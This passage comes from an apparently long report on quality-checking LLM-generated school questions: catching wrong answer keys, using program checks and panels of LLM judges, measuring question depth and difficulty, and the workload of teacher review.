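Even at a rate of 2.2%, a pupil who answers 20 questions has a 36% chance of meeting at least one incorrect question (1 − 0.978²⁰ = 0.36). Because the 2.2% is uncertain, the real chance could be as low as 20% or higher than 50%. In a class of 30 where every pupil answers 20 different questions, about 13 of the 600 questions would be incorrect.

The calculation assumes that faults are spread evenly. If they cluster in a difficult topic, most pupils will meet fewer, but those stuck on that topic will meet more.

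Suppose Tom gets one of the 13. The tutor estimates a 0.6 probability that he can add fractions with the same denominator, and he correctly answers 5/8. With the right key, the estimate would rise to 0.88, leaving him one right answer short of mastery. With 5/16 as the key, the tutor marks his answer wrong and the estimate drops to 0.24, leaving him three right answers short. Tom has also only recently stopped adding the denominators, and the tutor has just told him that he should have added them.

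A wrong answer key can also mark a pupil's mistake as correct. If Tom still added the denominators and answered 5/16, the tutor's estimate of his mastery would rise to 0.88. He would have no reason to question the marking and might move on with the same misconception.

The learner model can do little about this by itself, so it is far better to catch the question first. If a developer raised the slip value to allow for a 2.2% rate of wrong keys, Tom's estimate would still fall to 0.27, instead of 0.24.

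### Solving the question again

The most obvious automatic check is to have an LLM answer the question without seeing the key, then compare its answer with the key. *ReverseMath* (2026) describes a careful version. The system makes a new problem from an old one by hiding one of its numbers and asking for it, so the answer is known from the start. For example, it could turn Nadia's question into one in which she rides 11/12 of a mile in total, the first part is 2/3 of a mile, and the pupil has to find the second part. A second LLM then solves the problem, reports that it has no unique answer, or reports that the text gives away the hidden number. If it solves the problem, a program rejects the problem when the LLM's answer differs from the hidden number.

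An LLM should attempt each question several times, because it can make a random slip. The method also works on human-written questions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning in LLMs, used it to check the keys of 73 multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers reviewed every question where at most one model's answer matched the key. Two of the keys were wrong, both in a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. The other flagged questions were difficult, depended on an image, or referred back to an earlier question, so a mismatch is a reason to check a question but doesn't prove that its key is wrong.

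A match doesn't prove that the key is right, either, because five attempts by one model may repeat the same misreading, and a different model may share it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLMs tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. It makes sense to use a solver from a different company than the model that wrote the question, though this only reduces the problem.

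Solving a question is also a poor way to find out that it has no answer. In *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026), LLMs often answered one solvable part of a broken question as if it were the whole task. If Nadia's question leaves out the distance to her friend's house, a solver may assume one. If the question writer assumed the same distance, the answers will match.

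Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, tested how often six open models flag unsolvable mathematics problems. They used an existing collection of 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions, each with something essential missing or contradicted. Most models rarely flagged the unsolvable versions when simply told to solve each problem step by step, and the best two flagged about a quarter. Every model flagged far more when the instruction allowed it to answer that a problem was unsolvable, but false alarms also increased. The problems ranged from high-school to olympiad level, and the best model solved only 61% of the solvable ones in English, so a leading model might do much better on fractions. Still, the fix takes little extra work: the checker should first check whether the question has exactly one answer, and only then solve it. A false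 alarm wastes one question if a developer is filling a question bank, or lengthens the wait if a pupil is waiting for a question.

Questions with two defensible answers need a different approach. If a question asks for the common denominator of 2/3 and 1/4, every solver will probably choose 12, so the answer key will look correct even if 24 is also an option. To find the fault, the checker has to ask whether a pupil could justify each option.

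### Running a program

A program can do much of this checking exactly. For Nadia's question, a few lines of code can confirm that 2/3 + 1/4 is 11/12, that none of the distractors equals 11/12, and that the total is less than a mile if the story requires it. Algebra software can do the same for equations, and it recognises 2(x + 3) and 2x + 6 as the same answer. But the program checks only the sum it receives. If the question is how much of the trail is left and the LLM passes on 2/3 + 1/4, the program will confirm the wrong answer.

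The Taipei programming course shows how a program can fit into a larger process. Chung and colleagues built its question bank in four steps:

1. **Generate.** GPT-4o received the lecture material and a list of existing questions, so that it would not repeat them. It wrote two coding questions at a time, each with a sample solution and a set of tests. A test is an input together with the output that a correct program should return.
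2. **Test.** A Python script checked that the question, the solution and the tests were consistent.
3. **Revise.** If the script found a fault, its error messages went to a second LLM, Claude, which revised the question until it passed.
4. **Review.** Six people, three of them teaching assistants and three from the research team, checked every remaining question for accuracy and clear wording.

The resulting bank had about 500 questions, 50 for each of the ten modules, including ten in reserve. Some questions were true/false statements or asked students to fix faulty code, but most of the checking worked the same way. The trial's exam results don't measure how well the checks worked, because both groups used the same bank.

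One published example asks for a function that charges 3% tax on incomes below 10,000 dollars, 4% from 10,000 to 20,000, and 5% above that. The four example tests use incomes of 10,000, 20,000, 25,000 and 1,000,000. None is below 10,000, so a student who forgot the 3% band would pass all four. Unless the hidden tests included a lower income, the tutor would mark the incorrect program as correct.

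The other example asks the student, as a factory manager, to schedule ten jobs on three machines and minimise the finishing time. It then tells the student to take the longest job first and always give the next job to the machine with the least work. This strategy finishes the example's jobs in 18 units of time, which is the answer in the key. But the jobs can be split into three groups that each take 16 units (8 + 5 + 3, 7 + 6 + 3 and 5 + 4 + 4 + 3). A student who follows the strategy will get 18, while one who minimises the finishing time, as the question also requires, will fail. No script could have caught this, because the solution and the tests agree.

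LLM-written tests can also reject correct answers. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had LLMs write tests for programming problems and ran them on programs already known to be correct. The tests accepted only 19% to 42% of these programs, because they checked for requirements that weren't in the problem. When the team discarded every set of tests that rejected a known correct program, only 5% to 39% of the sets remained, and these wrongly rejected at most 5% of correct programs. The team repaired many of the discarded sets by running a correct program and copying its outputs into the tests.

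Most of these results come from open models that answered without reasoning first, and letting stronger models reason helped only in some cases. The Taipei script used a similar safeguard, requiring the sample solution to pass a set of tests. However, an LLM also wrote that solution, so the solution and the tests could contain the same misunderstanding. A solution written by a person, or at least by another model, is a stronger check.

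### Panels of LLM judges

Programs cannot check whether a history question is ambiguous or a story is confusing, so many developers ask several LLMs to vote, as Campus AI does. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether nine LLM judges are far more reliable than one, using leading models from seven families. The models judged how two short texts were related, for example whether one followed from the other, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people.

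How much a panel adds depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. If there are k judges and the average correlation between their errors is r, the panel is worth about this many independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In Kohli's main test the correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise this figure above 2.6. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel on one data set and better on two others. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

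Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Neither study used school questions. A panel may make fewer mistakes when checking the answer key for 3/8 + 2/8 than when judging how two sentences are related, because the arithmetic is much more clear-cut, but its judges are still likely to share the mistakes they do make.

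Judges may also prefer questions that resemble their own writing. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) compared LLM-written questions with human-vetted questions from the SAT, an American college-entrance test. A Gemini judge gave the SAT questions an average of 4.80 out of 5, GPT's questions 4.82 and Gemini's own 4.89. An OpenAI judge also put the SAT questions last, again by 0.02. The LLM-written questions may have been slightly better, but the paper suggests that the judges may simply have favoured the questions' format and phrasing. If so, a high score is weak evidence that a question works.

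The instructions matter too. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) includes a strict checklist for mathematics problems. A problem sensibly fails if it lacks information, contradicts itself, has more than one reading or needs an unstated assumption. But it also fails if it allows more than one approach or contains unnecessary information, and teachers often want problems with these features. Tan and colleagues found that their judges rejected some valid problems for including extra information that the pupil was meant to ignore.

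A supplier's claim that its judge agrees with experts 93% of the time can be almost meaningless, because a judge can reach that figure while missing most of the bad questions. Chen and colleagues, whose system writes questions for American English lessons, trained a small model to copy the verdicts of their main LLM judge. The small model agreed with the main judge on 93.4% of questions but caught only 8.3% of those the main judge had failed. A program that passed every question would have scored 93.3%, because the main judge had passed most of them. When training put more emphasis on failures, the small model caught 63.1% of them, but the main judge had passed about 85% of the questions it rejected.

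A school or developer should ask how many faulty questions a checker catches and how many good ones it rejects. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. For a fractions tutor, a teacher could take 100 sound questions, put a known fault into 50 of them, and count how many of the faulty and sound questions the checker rejects.

### A model that attacks the question

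An LLM that is asked to check its own work often approves it. CLAIM, the system in *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, instead tells the model to find a way of breaking the question. The model first drafts a question as the architect. The system then keeps the conversation open and gives the same model a new role as a hostile reviewer, which can see the draft and usually the reasoning behind it. For fill-in-the-blank questions, the reviewer carries out five attacks:

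- Put each answer in the key into the blank, and delete any that changes the meaning or does not fit the grammar.
- Think of three to five other words that an expert might write, and add those that fit.
- Read the two or three words before the blank. If most people could complete the phrase from habit, as with "badge of ____", rewrite it.
- Check that the passage does not give the answer away somewhere else.
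- Check the explanation, including any letter counts, claims that only one answer is possible, and uses of "proves" where "suggests" would be more accurate.

Multiple-choice questions get a shorter review. The reviewer returns a corrected question, but if this step fails, the system uses the original draft. A separate commercial LLM judge then scores the question against more than 100 criteria, and its comments go back into the system. Later prompts include three accepted questions, three rejected questions with the reasons for rejection, and up to ten relevant rules from a store of 44,844.

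In the final run, 97.8% of 9,074 questions passed. Three other LLMs then judged samples of 100 questions of each type, without access to the original verdicts.

| Judge | Multiple-choice questions accepted | Fill-in-the-blank questions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 98% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 67% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97% | 87% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 99% |

The multiple-choice results hold up well, but the fill-in-the-blank results depend heavily on the judge. Agreement between the original judge and the others was only about 0.13 after allowing for how rare failures were in the final run, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other judges did not agree much better with one another. The 97.8% is the share of questions that satisfied one judge, after the system had been adapted to that judge's comments for weeks. No teachers or pupils tested the questions. The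 team also changed many parts of the system, so the results do not show how much the attacks contributed.

When the other judges rejected a fill-in-the-blank question that the original judge had passed, they usually objected that the key left out a valid answer. This was the reason for 12 of GPT-5.1's 13 rejections. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen and colleagues report that across the system's 43,227 scored questions, keys that left out a good answer outnumbered those that included a bad one by ten to one. When they planted both kinds of error in answer lists and asked LLMs to find them, the models found the wrong answers six to seven times as often as the missing ones. A reviewer can test an answer that is on the list, but has to think of a missing one to notice it. The second of the five attacks is meant to make the reviewer do this, but the reviewer is the same model that left the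 answer out.

Checking each answer is often better than relying on a list of acceptable ones. The models were much better at judging whether a given answer was acceptable than at listing all the acceptable answers. When a simple rule existed, they could write it as a program almost perfectly. For Nadia's question, the rule is "any fraction equal to 11/12". If there is no such rule, as in most English questions, the tutor can accept the answers on its list and send any other answer to an LLM or a teacher before marking it wrong.

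### When a fault gets through

Some faulty questions will get past any checks, so the tutor needs a way for pupils to report them. The Taipei platform had a button for reporting problems, and the research team responded within 12 hours. Because all the students shared one question bank, a single report could protect everyone who had not yet reached the question. If the tutor writes a question on the spot for Tom, only Tom can report it, and an eleven-year-old whose answer is marked wrong will probably assume he made the mistake.

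In a shared bank, another warning sign is that most of the pupils who do well on a skill choose the same "wrong" option. Someone should then check the answer key. If they correct it, the tutor should re-mark every answer to that question and recalculate the estimates that followed. This would restore the 0.88 Tom had earned, but only if the tutor has kept the question, the key and his answer.

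## Checking that questions are deep enough and hard enough

If Nadia's tutor set her forty sums like 2/3 + 1/4, all forty could be clear, solvable and correctly marked, but she would get no practice in explaining why the method works or in spotting somebody else's mistake. If she found them all easy, the tutor would also gain very little information from her answers. A developer therefore also needs to check depth, which is the kind of thinking a question requires, and difficulty, which is how likely pupils are to get it wrong. People often confuse the two, and many question generators fail to distinguish them.

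### One topic at three depths

The simplest way to describe a question's depth is by what the pupil has to do. The three questions below all involve adding fractions with different denominators.

| Task | Question | What Nadia has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | What is 2/3 + 1/4? | Carry out the method |
| Evaluate | "If you add two fractions that are each less than 1, the total is always less than 1." Is this true? | Test a general claim and find an exception, such as 2/3 + 3/4 |
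| Analyse | Sam says that 2/3 + 1/4 = 3/7. What did he do, and how could he tell that it is wrong without working out the right answer? | Reconstruct his reasoning and see that the total must be more than 2/3 |

Tan and colleagues, whose comparison of human-written and LLM-written problems supplied the solvability figures above, use these three types and six more. In three of the six, a pupil has to interpret what a number means in a story, connect two representations of the same thing (such as an equation and a graph), or construct her own representation. The other three are recalling a fact, classifying objects, and creating something open-ended, such as a data set with a given mean.

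Many question generators use an older scale, Bloom's taxonomy, published in 1956 by Benjamin Bloom, whose claim about human tutoring appeared earlier, and his colleagues. The revised version has six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. On this scale, the sum is "apply", and the other two questions are "evaluate" and "analyse".

The taxonomy is a useful reminder to vary the questions, but it's a poor measure of how much thought they require. It ranks "evaluate" above "analyse", yet explaining Sam's mistake (analyse) probably takes more thought than finding one exception to a rule (evaluate). The verbs can also mislead, since "Evaluate 2/3 + 1/4" is only a sum. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a study of how LLMs assess their own abilities, has a sensible rule for labelling, which is to choose the lowest level that fully accounts for what the task requires, however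 complex the subject looks. Even then, the level depends on the pupil. If the class discussed Sam's mistake yesterday, Nadia may only have to remember the explanation.

Mathematics teachers also have their own four-level scale. Memorisation and "procedures without connections" make low demands on pupils, while "procedures with connections" and "doing mathematics" make high ones. "Procedures with connections" means using a method in a way that shows why it works, such as shading a grid of 100 squares to turn 3/8 into a percentage. The scale came out of a five-year study of American middle schools. *Baseline Performance of AI Tools in Classifying Cognitive Demand of Mathematical Tasks* (Fox, Robles and colleagues, 2026) reports that pupils in that study almost never did demanding thinking on undemanding tasks. So a tutor that sets only routine sums limits what its pupils can practise, however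 well it chooses them.

### What language models write by default

Tan and colleagues took their 1,477 human-written problems from the ends of lessons in Illustrative Mathematics, a well-regarded American curriculum. They gave six LLMs a summary of each unit's aims and asked for one practice problem at a time. After removing the problems that failed their quality checks, they had another LLM sort the rest into the nine types. Its labels matched a person's in 88 of 100 cases.

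Compute tasks made up about 49% of the human-written problems and 81% of the LLMs' problems. Compute and construct tasks together made up about 96% of the LLMs' problems, while analyse and connect tasks each made up less than 1%. At that rate, a pupil could expect fewer than one question like the one about Sam in every 100.

The LLMs' problems were also more alike in wording than the human-written ones, scoring 73% to 136% higher on a measure of how many short runs of words two problems share.

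The team then tried two prompts designed to produce more variety. One asked for 20 possible problems with an estimate of how probable each was, and the other for 20 problems that represented "diverse instructional values". Compute tasks fell from 81% to 64%, which is still well above the human share. Analyse, connect and create tasks remained about as rare as before.

Much of the new variety was superficial. The vocabulary of the interpret tasks grew by 91% and that of the evaluate tasks by 74%, although these types still made up less than 5% of the problems. When the team replaced names and numbers with placeholders, between 25% and 51% of the two leading models' apparent improvement in wording disappeared. This matters for a tutor that personalises stories, because Nadia's questions could be about cycling on Monday, baking on Tuesday and a video game on Wednesday, and a parent looking through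 them might not notice that she was doing the same kind of problem every day.

The study excluded problems that depended on images or tables. Those probably include many connect and interpret tasks, such as matching a graph to an equation, so the full curriculum may be more varied than the 49% suggests. The prompts also never mentioned task types. They asked for a practice problem with one main activity, and many people would take "practice problem" to mean a calculation. Curriculum writers can also plan a mix across a lesson, which a model writing one problem at a time can't do. The results therefore show what a teacher is likely to get from an ordinary request, but not what LLMs could write if asked for a particular type.

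Nobody has shown that the 49% share in human-written materials is the right target. Tan and colleagues point out that these materials also lean towards routine work. A pupil who has only just started learning about common denominators may need to do several plain sums first.

### Do human examples or quotas work better?

One remedy is to train a model on human-written problems. Tan and colleagues trained two small open models this way, using ten of the 20 units for training and the other ten for testing. Compute and construct tasks still made up 96% of the acceptable problems, and the other seven types made up 4%. A larger model might learn more from the examples, but about half of them were computations, so imitation alone was unlikely to produce many questions like the one about Sam.

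Another remedy is a quota, in which the program sets the level of the next question, such as analyse, and states it in the prompt. Tan and colleagues did not test this. *From Memorization to Creation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest test, in which six LLMs wrote computer science questions from an expert's example. The prompt either stated the example's topic and Bloom level or left the model to infer them. Stating both raised the share of questions at the intended level for five of the six models, and the best one improved from 40% to 58%. Questions that missed the level were usually too high, with between 53% and 65% of the misses at least two levels above the target.

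These figures are less reliable than they look. The target levels for the computer science questions came from a list of verbs, and a panel of older LLMs judged the results. On a set of social science questions, the panel's labels matched experts' labels only 47% of the time. Most of the models that wrote the questions were also small and well behind those available in late 2026. The direction of the result is believable, but a school shouldn't give much weight to the 58% figure.

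Fox and colleagues' study, *Can AI Tools Transform Low-Demand Math Tasks?* (2026), is small, but its evidence is stronger because human experts judged the results. They gave 11 AI tools a guide to the four-level scale and asked them to turn six low-demand tasks into "procedures with connections". The tools succeeded 64% of the time. Individual tools ranged from 33% to 83%, but each had only six tasks, so the lowest scorer succeeded twice and the highest five times. Tools made for teachers did little better than general chatbots (65% against 61%).

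The tools failed in both directions, adding too little depth to some tasks and too much to others. One task was to give the decimal and percentage equivalents of 1/2 and 1/4. Magic School, a tool for teachers, changed the fractions to 3/4 and 2/5, specified long division, and added requests to explain and draw. The experts called these requests "window dressing" because pupils still only had to follow the stated method. Another task was to decide whether 4/100 is less than 4/96. Coteach, also made for teachers, turned this into a seven-part project about school gardens, in which pupils had to find a general rule and invent a problem of their own. That might make a good lesson, but it would be useless in a tutor where pupils are expected to answer within a minute or two.

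So a program that requests a type of question also has to check that it got that type. An LLM can do part of this checking. In their earlier study, Fox and colleagues asked the same 11 tools to place 12 tasks on the four-level scale. The tools chose the right level 62% of the time and relied too much on surface features such as the word "procedure", but they confused high demand with low demand in only about 5% of cases. A developer could reasonably use an LLM to count how many questions in a bank make high demands, and leave the finer distinctions to a teacher. However, the test was very small, and half of the serious errors came from one of the 12 tasks.

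For some types of question, it may be easier not to rely on the LLM's judgement. The specification for Nadia's question already lists three mistakes and the answer each one produces. A template can turn any of them into an analyse task: "[Name] says that 2/3 + 1/4 = 3/7. Which of these describes the mistake?" The options are the descriptions of the three mistakes, and the specification already records which one produces 3/7. This format also makes marking easier, because many deeper questions require a written explanation, and a tutor can mark an answer like 11/12 far more reliably. Choosing a description is less demanding than writing one, but it is still a different task from adding the fractions.

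None of these studies measured whether pupils learned more from the deeper questions.

### Measuring difficulty

A question can be difficult without being deep, or vice versa. Most eleven-year-olds would get 17/23 + 11/19 wrong, although it is a calculation task. Asking whether 2/3 + 1/4 could be less than 2/3 requires some reasoning, but most would get it right.

Measured difficulty is the share of pupils who answer a question wrongly. If 30 pupils try it and nine get it wrong, its measured difficulty is 0.3. This figure is unreliable because it depends on which pupils tried the question. A tutor that adapts to its pupils makes the problem worse, because it gives hard questions mainly to strong pupils. If 30% of a weaker group miss one question and 30% of a stronger group miss another, the second question is probably harder, but both have a measured difficulty of 0.3.

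Item response theory, the standard method in large tests, deals with this by estimating pupils' ability and questions' difficulty together. It puts both on one scale, usually with the average pupil at 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In a common version, the chance that a pupil answers correctly is:

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here *θ* is the pupil's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the pupil has an even chance of answering correctly. The question's discrimination, *a*, is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. A question with a high *a* separates stronger pupils from weaker ones well. If *a* is close to zero, strong and weak pupils do about equally well, so the question provides almost no information about who knows the skill.

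For example, if a question has a difficulty of −0.45 and a discrimination of 1.3, the average pupil has a 64% chance of getting it right, and a pupil one standard deviation above average has an 87% chance.

### Labels that do not match pupils' answers

Many generators label each question easy, medium or hard as they write it. An and Wang (2026), in *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty*, checked such labels against students' answers in two data science courses at Drexel University. Two small LLMs wrote 378 questions in sets of six, two at each level. Students took short quizzes every 15 to 20 minutes during lectures, without seeing the labels. Over ten weeks, 54 students gave 7,888 answers to 311 of the questions.

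The correlation between the difficulty label and measured difficulty was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The correlation between the model's assigned Bloom level and measured difficulty was 0.02. The label and the Bloom level had a correlation of 0.90, so the models barely distinguished depth from difficulty. Questions labelled "hard" also had longer wording, longer options and more numbers, yet students found questions with longer options slightly easier.

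However, everyone who answered got the question right on about 70% of the questions. With so many questions tied for easiest, measured difficulty varied too little for a correlation to be very informative. Each question also had only about 25 answers, so whether anyone got it wrong was partly due to chance. The labels might have performed better on harder material.

The ties don't fully explain the result. Roughly 93 of the questions were missed by at least one student. If the labels had worked perfectly, all of these would have been labelled "hard", and the correlation would have been about 0.8 despite the ties (assuming the three labels were about equally common among the questions used). A correlation of 0.06 means the missed questions were spread almost evenly across the three labels. The more practical finding for a school may be that the models could label a question "hard" when the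 whole class got it right.

Some developers confuse depth with difficulty in their instructions to the model. Chen and colleagues, whose system writes questions for American English lessons, define difficulty with a rubric based on Bloom's taxonomy. A hard question for grade 3 must require pupils to evaluate a point of view, and one for grade 12 must require them to bring several interpretations together. This stops the model from making a question hard by using obscure words. But no pupils answered the questions, so nobody knows whether pupils would find the "hard" ones harder.

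### The large field study

Isley, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams*, report much better results, though they measured something different. They analysed answers from 1,686 students in 91 American college classes. In 71 of the classes, students took a ten-question exam that an LLM had written from their own course materials. In the other 20, all statistics classes, students answered questions from a practice paper for Advanced Placement Statistics. Neither the students nor their instructors knew where the questions came from.

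OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the questions one at a time, and an LLM judge labelled each one good or bad. The next prompt included examples of both. Once there were 20 good questions, a final round of judging removed any that did not suit the course or had a disputed answer, and kept the ten rated hardest.

| | LLM-written questions | Advanced Placement questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 60% | 39% |
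| Average difficulty (b) | −0.45 | 0.35 |
| Average discrimination (a) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Highest reliability of a ten-question exam | 0.79 | 0.72 |

The LLM's questions were clearly easier than the experts' questions. They separated stronger students from weaker ones about as well, and the small difference could be due to chance. This is the best evidence so far that generated questions can work as test questions with real students.

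The comparison isn't fair, though, because Isley and colleagues did not assign the exams at random, and the LLM's questions covered many subjects while the experts' covered only statistics. An LLM also picked the experts' questions for each class, starting with the hardest. All the students had taken the same reasoning test at the start of term, but this puts both groups on one scale only if their abilities changed by the same amount by the end of term.

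None of the LLM's questions had low discrimination, compared with 8% of the experts' questions. But only about 17 students per class answered a typical LLM question, while an average of about 200 answered each expert question. The statistical model pulls estimates based on few answers towards the average, so some weak LLM questions may look ordinary because too few students answered them.

The study is more consistent with An and Wang's result than it first appears. A question can separate strong students from weak ones even if its author does not know how hard it is. Isley and colleagues did not test the judge's difficulty ratings, and students got 60% right on the ten questions it had rated hardest. The timing also differed. The Drexel students answered within minutes of hearing the material, while the students in this study took an exam near the end of term. The same question may be harder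 after that delay.

### Predicting difficulty without pupils

If an LLM's own label is unreliable, a developer might ask a different model to read the question and predict how hard it is. Wang and colleagues, who found that LLMs struggle to recognise hard questions, tested this with 1,443 questions from a college admissions test of reading and writing, each with a known difficulty level. The best LLM, GPT-4.1, chose the right level 62% of the time, with a correlation of 0.60. That is far better than the Drexel result, but the correlation fell to 0.50 when the researchers let the model's answers vary more at random.

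Newer models did worse, with GPT-5.4 recognising fewer than 5% of the hard questions and rating 57% of them as easy. The researchers suggest a "curse of knowledge", where a model that can easily answer every question is poor at judging what students find hard. Telling GPT-4.1 to answer as a weak student made it much better at spotting hard questions but worse at spotting easy ones, so its overall accuracy hardly changed. A much smaller model trained on about 1,000 questions with known levels did slightly better than all the LLMs, with a correlation of 0.63. A supplier that already has a bank of questions with measured levels could train a similar model.

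A more promising method is to simulate a class. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, used 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from the main national assessment in the United States, for which the real success rates are public. When they asked LLMs directly what percentage of pupils would answer each question correctly, the estimates had almost no correlation with the real figures. They then had the LLMs play 300 pupils at four levels of ability and counted how many answered each question correctly. A combination of three models reached correlations of 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12.

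Models that were worse at mathematics were generally better at simulating pupils. Llama 3.3 70B, which could solve 92% of the questions, produced a poor simulation, presumably because it had trouble making the kinds of mistakes that pupils make. Giving the simulated pupils a variety of first names also improved the predictions. The researchers don't know why, and they warn that the model's answers may reflect stereotypes about the names.

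There are good reasons not to rely on these figures yet. The questions are public and may have been in the models' training data. The team also chose the three best models after seeing how well each matched the real results, which makes the combination look better than it would on new questions. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt to simulate students on a database course reached a correlation of only 0.35, and that such simulations are sensitive to the choice of model and prompt.

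Simulated pupils are also bad at reproducing real pupils' mistakes. In Acquaye and colleagues' study, the simulated pupils' most popular wrong answer matched real pupils' for only 31% to 47% of the questions, compared with 20% to 25% for guessing. *StudentSim* (2026) cites similar mismatches in other research. So a simulation might help a developer put 500 new questions in rough order of difficulty, but the developer shouldn't use it to decide whether 3/7 is a good distractor.

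### Too few answers

There is no direct evidence of a new question's difficulty until pupils have answered it, which developers call the cold-start problem. Even then, a handful of answers gives only a rough estimate. If a share p of n pupils answer correctly, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 25 answers with 70% correct, that is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 25) = 0.092, or about nine percentage points.

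| Number of answers | Standard error | Likely range for the true share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9 points | 52% to 88% |
| 100 | 5 points | 61% to 79% |
| 400 | 2 points | 66% to 74% |

Twenty-five answers to a question are enough to show whether it is very easy or very hard, but too few to show whether pupils will get it right 65% or 80% of the time. A tutor needs that sort of precision to keep a pupil at a certain success rate.

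A question written on the spot for one pupil gets only one answer. If the pupil gets it right, they may know the skill or the question may be easy, and no statistical method can separate the two explanations. Most of the personalised exercises at Campus AI have this problem.

When few pupils have answered a new question, a program can estimate its difficulty by also using results from other questions made from the same template. It counts their average as a certain number of extra answers. Suppose pupils get 60% of those questions right, and the program counts this as 20 answers, 12 of them correct. If the first five pupils all get the new question right, the program estimates that (12 + 5) / (20 + 5) = 68% of pupils will do so, rather than 100%. Isley and colleagues' model does something similar across all their questions.

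The questions in a family have to be about equally hard, though. The sums 1/2 + 1/4 and 5/6 + 3/8 both have different denominators, but the first needs only one fraction rewritten and the second needs both. If the program puts them in the same family, it will overestimate the difficulty of the first and underestimate that of the second. Once some questions in a family have enough answers, a developer can compare their success rates and split the family if the rates differ too much.

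A shared question bank is a simpler way to help measure how hard each question is. Suppose 2,000 pupils each answer 20 questions. If the tutor writes every question afresh, each of the 40,000 questions gets only one answer. If it draws them from a bank of 500, each question gets 80 answers on average, which gives the share of pupils who answer correctly with a standard error of about five percentage points. The tutor can still personalise the choice and order of questions, and the names in the stories.

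Testing companies usually try out new questions by hiding them among established ones in a live test. According to Wang and colleagues, the companies then review the results and accept, revise or reject each question, which can take several months or even a year. *Synthetic Student Responses* (2026) calls these trials effective but slow and costly. Trials are easier for an AI tutor, because pupils use it every day and a misjudged practice question does less harm than a misjudged exam question. The tutor could make one question in ten a new one and leave pupils' answers to it out of the learner model until it has a rough estimate of the question's difficulty.

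The tutor should give these trial questions to randomly chosen pupils who are working on the skill. If its usual algorithm chose who received them, questions labelled "hard" would go mostly to strong pupils, whose success would make the questions look easier than they are. The first estimate of difficulty can come from the LLM's label or a simulated class, provided that pupils' real answers soon outweigh it.

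The same trial can reveal bad questions as well as mislabelled ones. A new question with very low discrimination may be faulty, or it may test something other than fractions, so somebody should read it before more pupils see it.

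## How teachers review generated questions

A program can check a question's answer key, but only the teacher can judge whether the class has learned the method yet or whether the story in a question would upset a pupil. A "teacher in the loop" is a teacher who can see, change or reject generated material before or while pupils use it. In practice, the phrase may mean that a teacher reads every question, or only that she could look at a report at the end of the week, so a school should ask the supplier which one it means.

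### Five forms of oversight

| Form of oversight | Faults it catches best | Faults that still reach pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every question first | Anything a teacher can find by reading and solving the question | Faults she overlooks, and questions that are harder or easier than they look |
| Approving a question bank or a template | The same, plus a bad rule that would spoil every question from a template | Faults she overlooks, and questions that do not suit a particular class |
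| Checking a sample | Faults that occur often | Most rare faults |
| Handling flagged cases | Faults that a program, an LLM judge or a pupil has picked up | Faults that nobody flags |
| Watching results after release | Wrong keys, misleading options and wrong difficulty labels | Every fault, until enough pupils have answered |

Many of the educators interviewed for *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025) preferred to limit the risk of errors by using LLMs only for fixed material that they could review before students saw it. This rules out questions generated while students practise.

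A specialist and a teacher can share the work of approving a question bank. *Shiksha Copilot* (2025), a study of AI-written lesson plans in low-resource schools, describes how curators corrected errors and made the plans suitable for general use before teachers adapted them to their own classes. With a bank of fractions questions, one specialist could check the answer keys for many schools, and each teacher could then choose the questions that suit her pupils.

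Flagging works only if somebody notices the fault. In *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026), a report on a course that replaced lectures with weekly tests, seven of the 18 students said they could rarely or only sometimes tell when an AI explanation was wrong. Eleven-year-olds are unlikely to do better. The AI that marked the tests also flagged answers it was unsure about for a person to review. This saves a lot of time, but it misses errors the AI is confident about.

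Watching results requires a shared bank, because one pupil's answer to a question shows no pattern.

### Reading six hundred questions

If 30 pupils each get 20 questions of their own, the teacher has 600 to read. At 30 seconds each, that takes five hours.

Thirty seconds is optimistic for a question with four options, two hints and feedback on each mistake. At two minutes each, the 600 questions would take 20 hours to review. Teachers gave 13.5% of exercises a label other than "good" in Beauchesne and colleagues' audit of Campus AI, which would be 81 of the 600. The teachers who used ChatGPT to personalise problems needed about four minutes for each, so repairing 81 questions at that speed would add more than five hours. It is usually quicker to reject a poor question and let the tutor supply another.

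Teachers can review a shared question bank much faster than separate questions for each pupil. A teacher can read a bank of 500 questions shared by 2,000 pupils in a little over four hours, but reading 20 separate questions for each pupil would take 333 hours. Templates can be even quicker to review. Nadia's template produces only 17 sums, so a teacher could check its rules and then read every sum in under ten minutes.

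### What a sample can show

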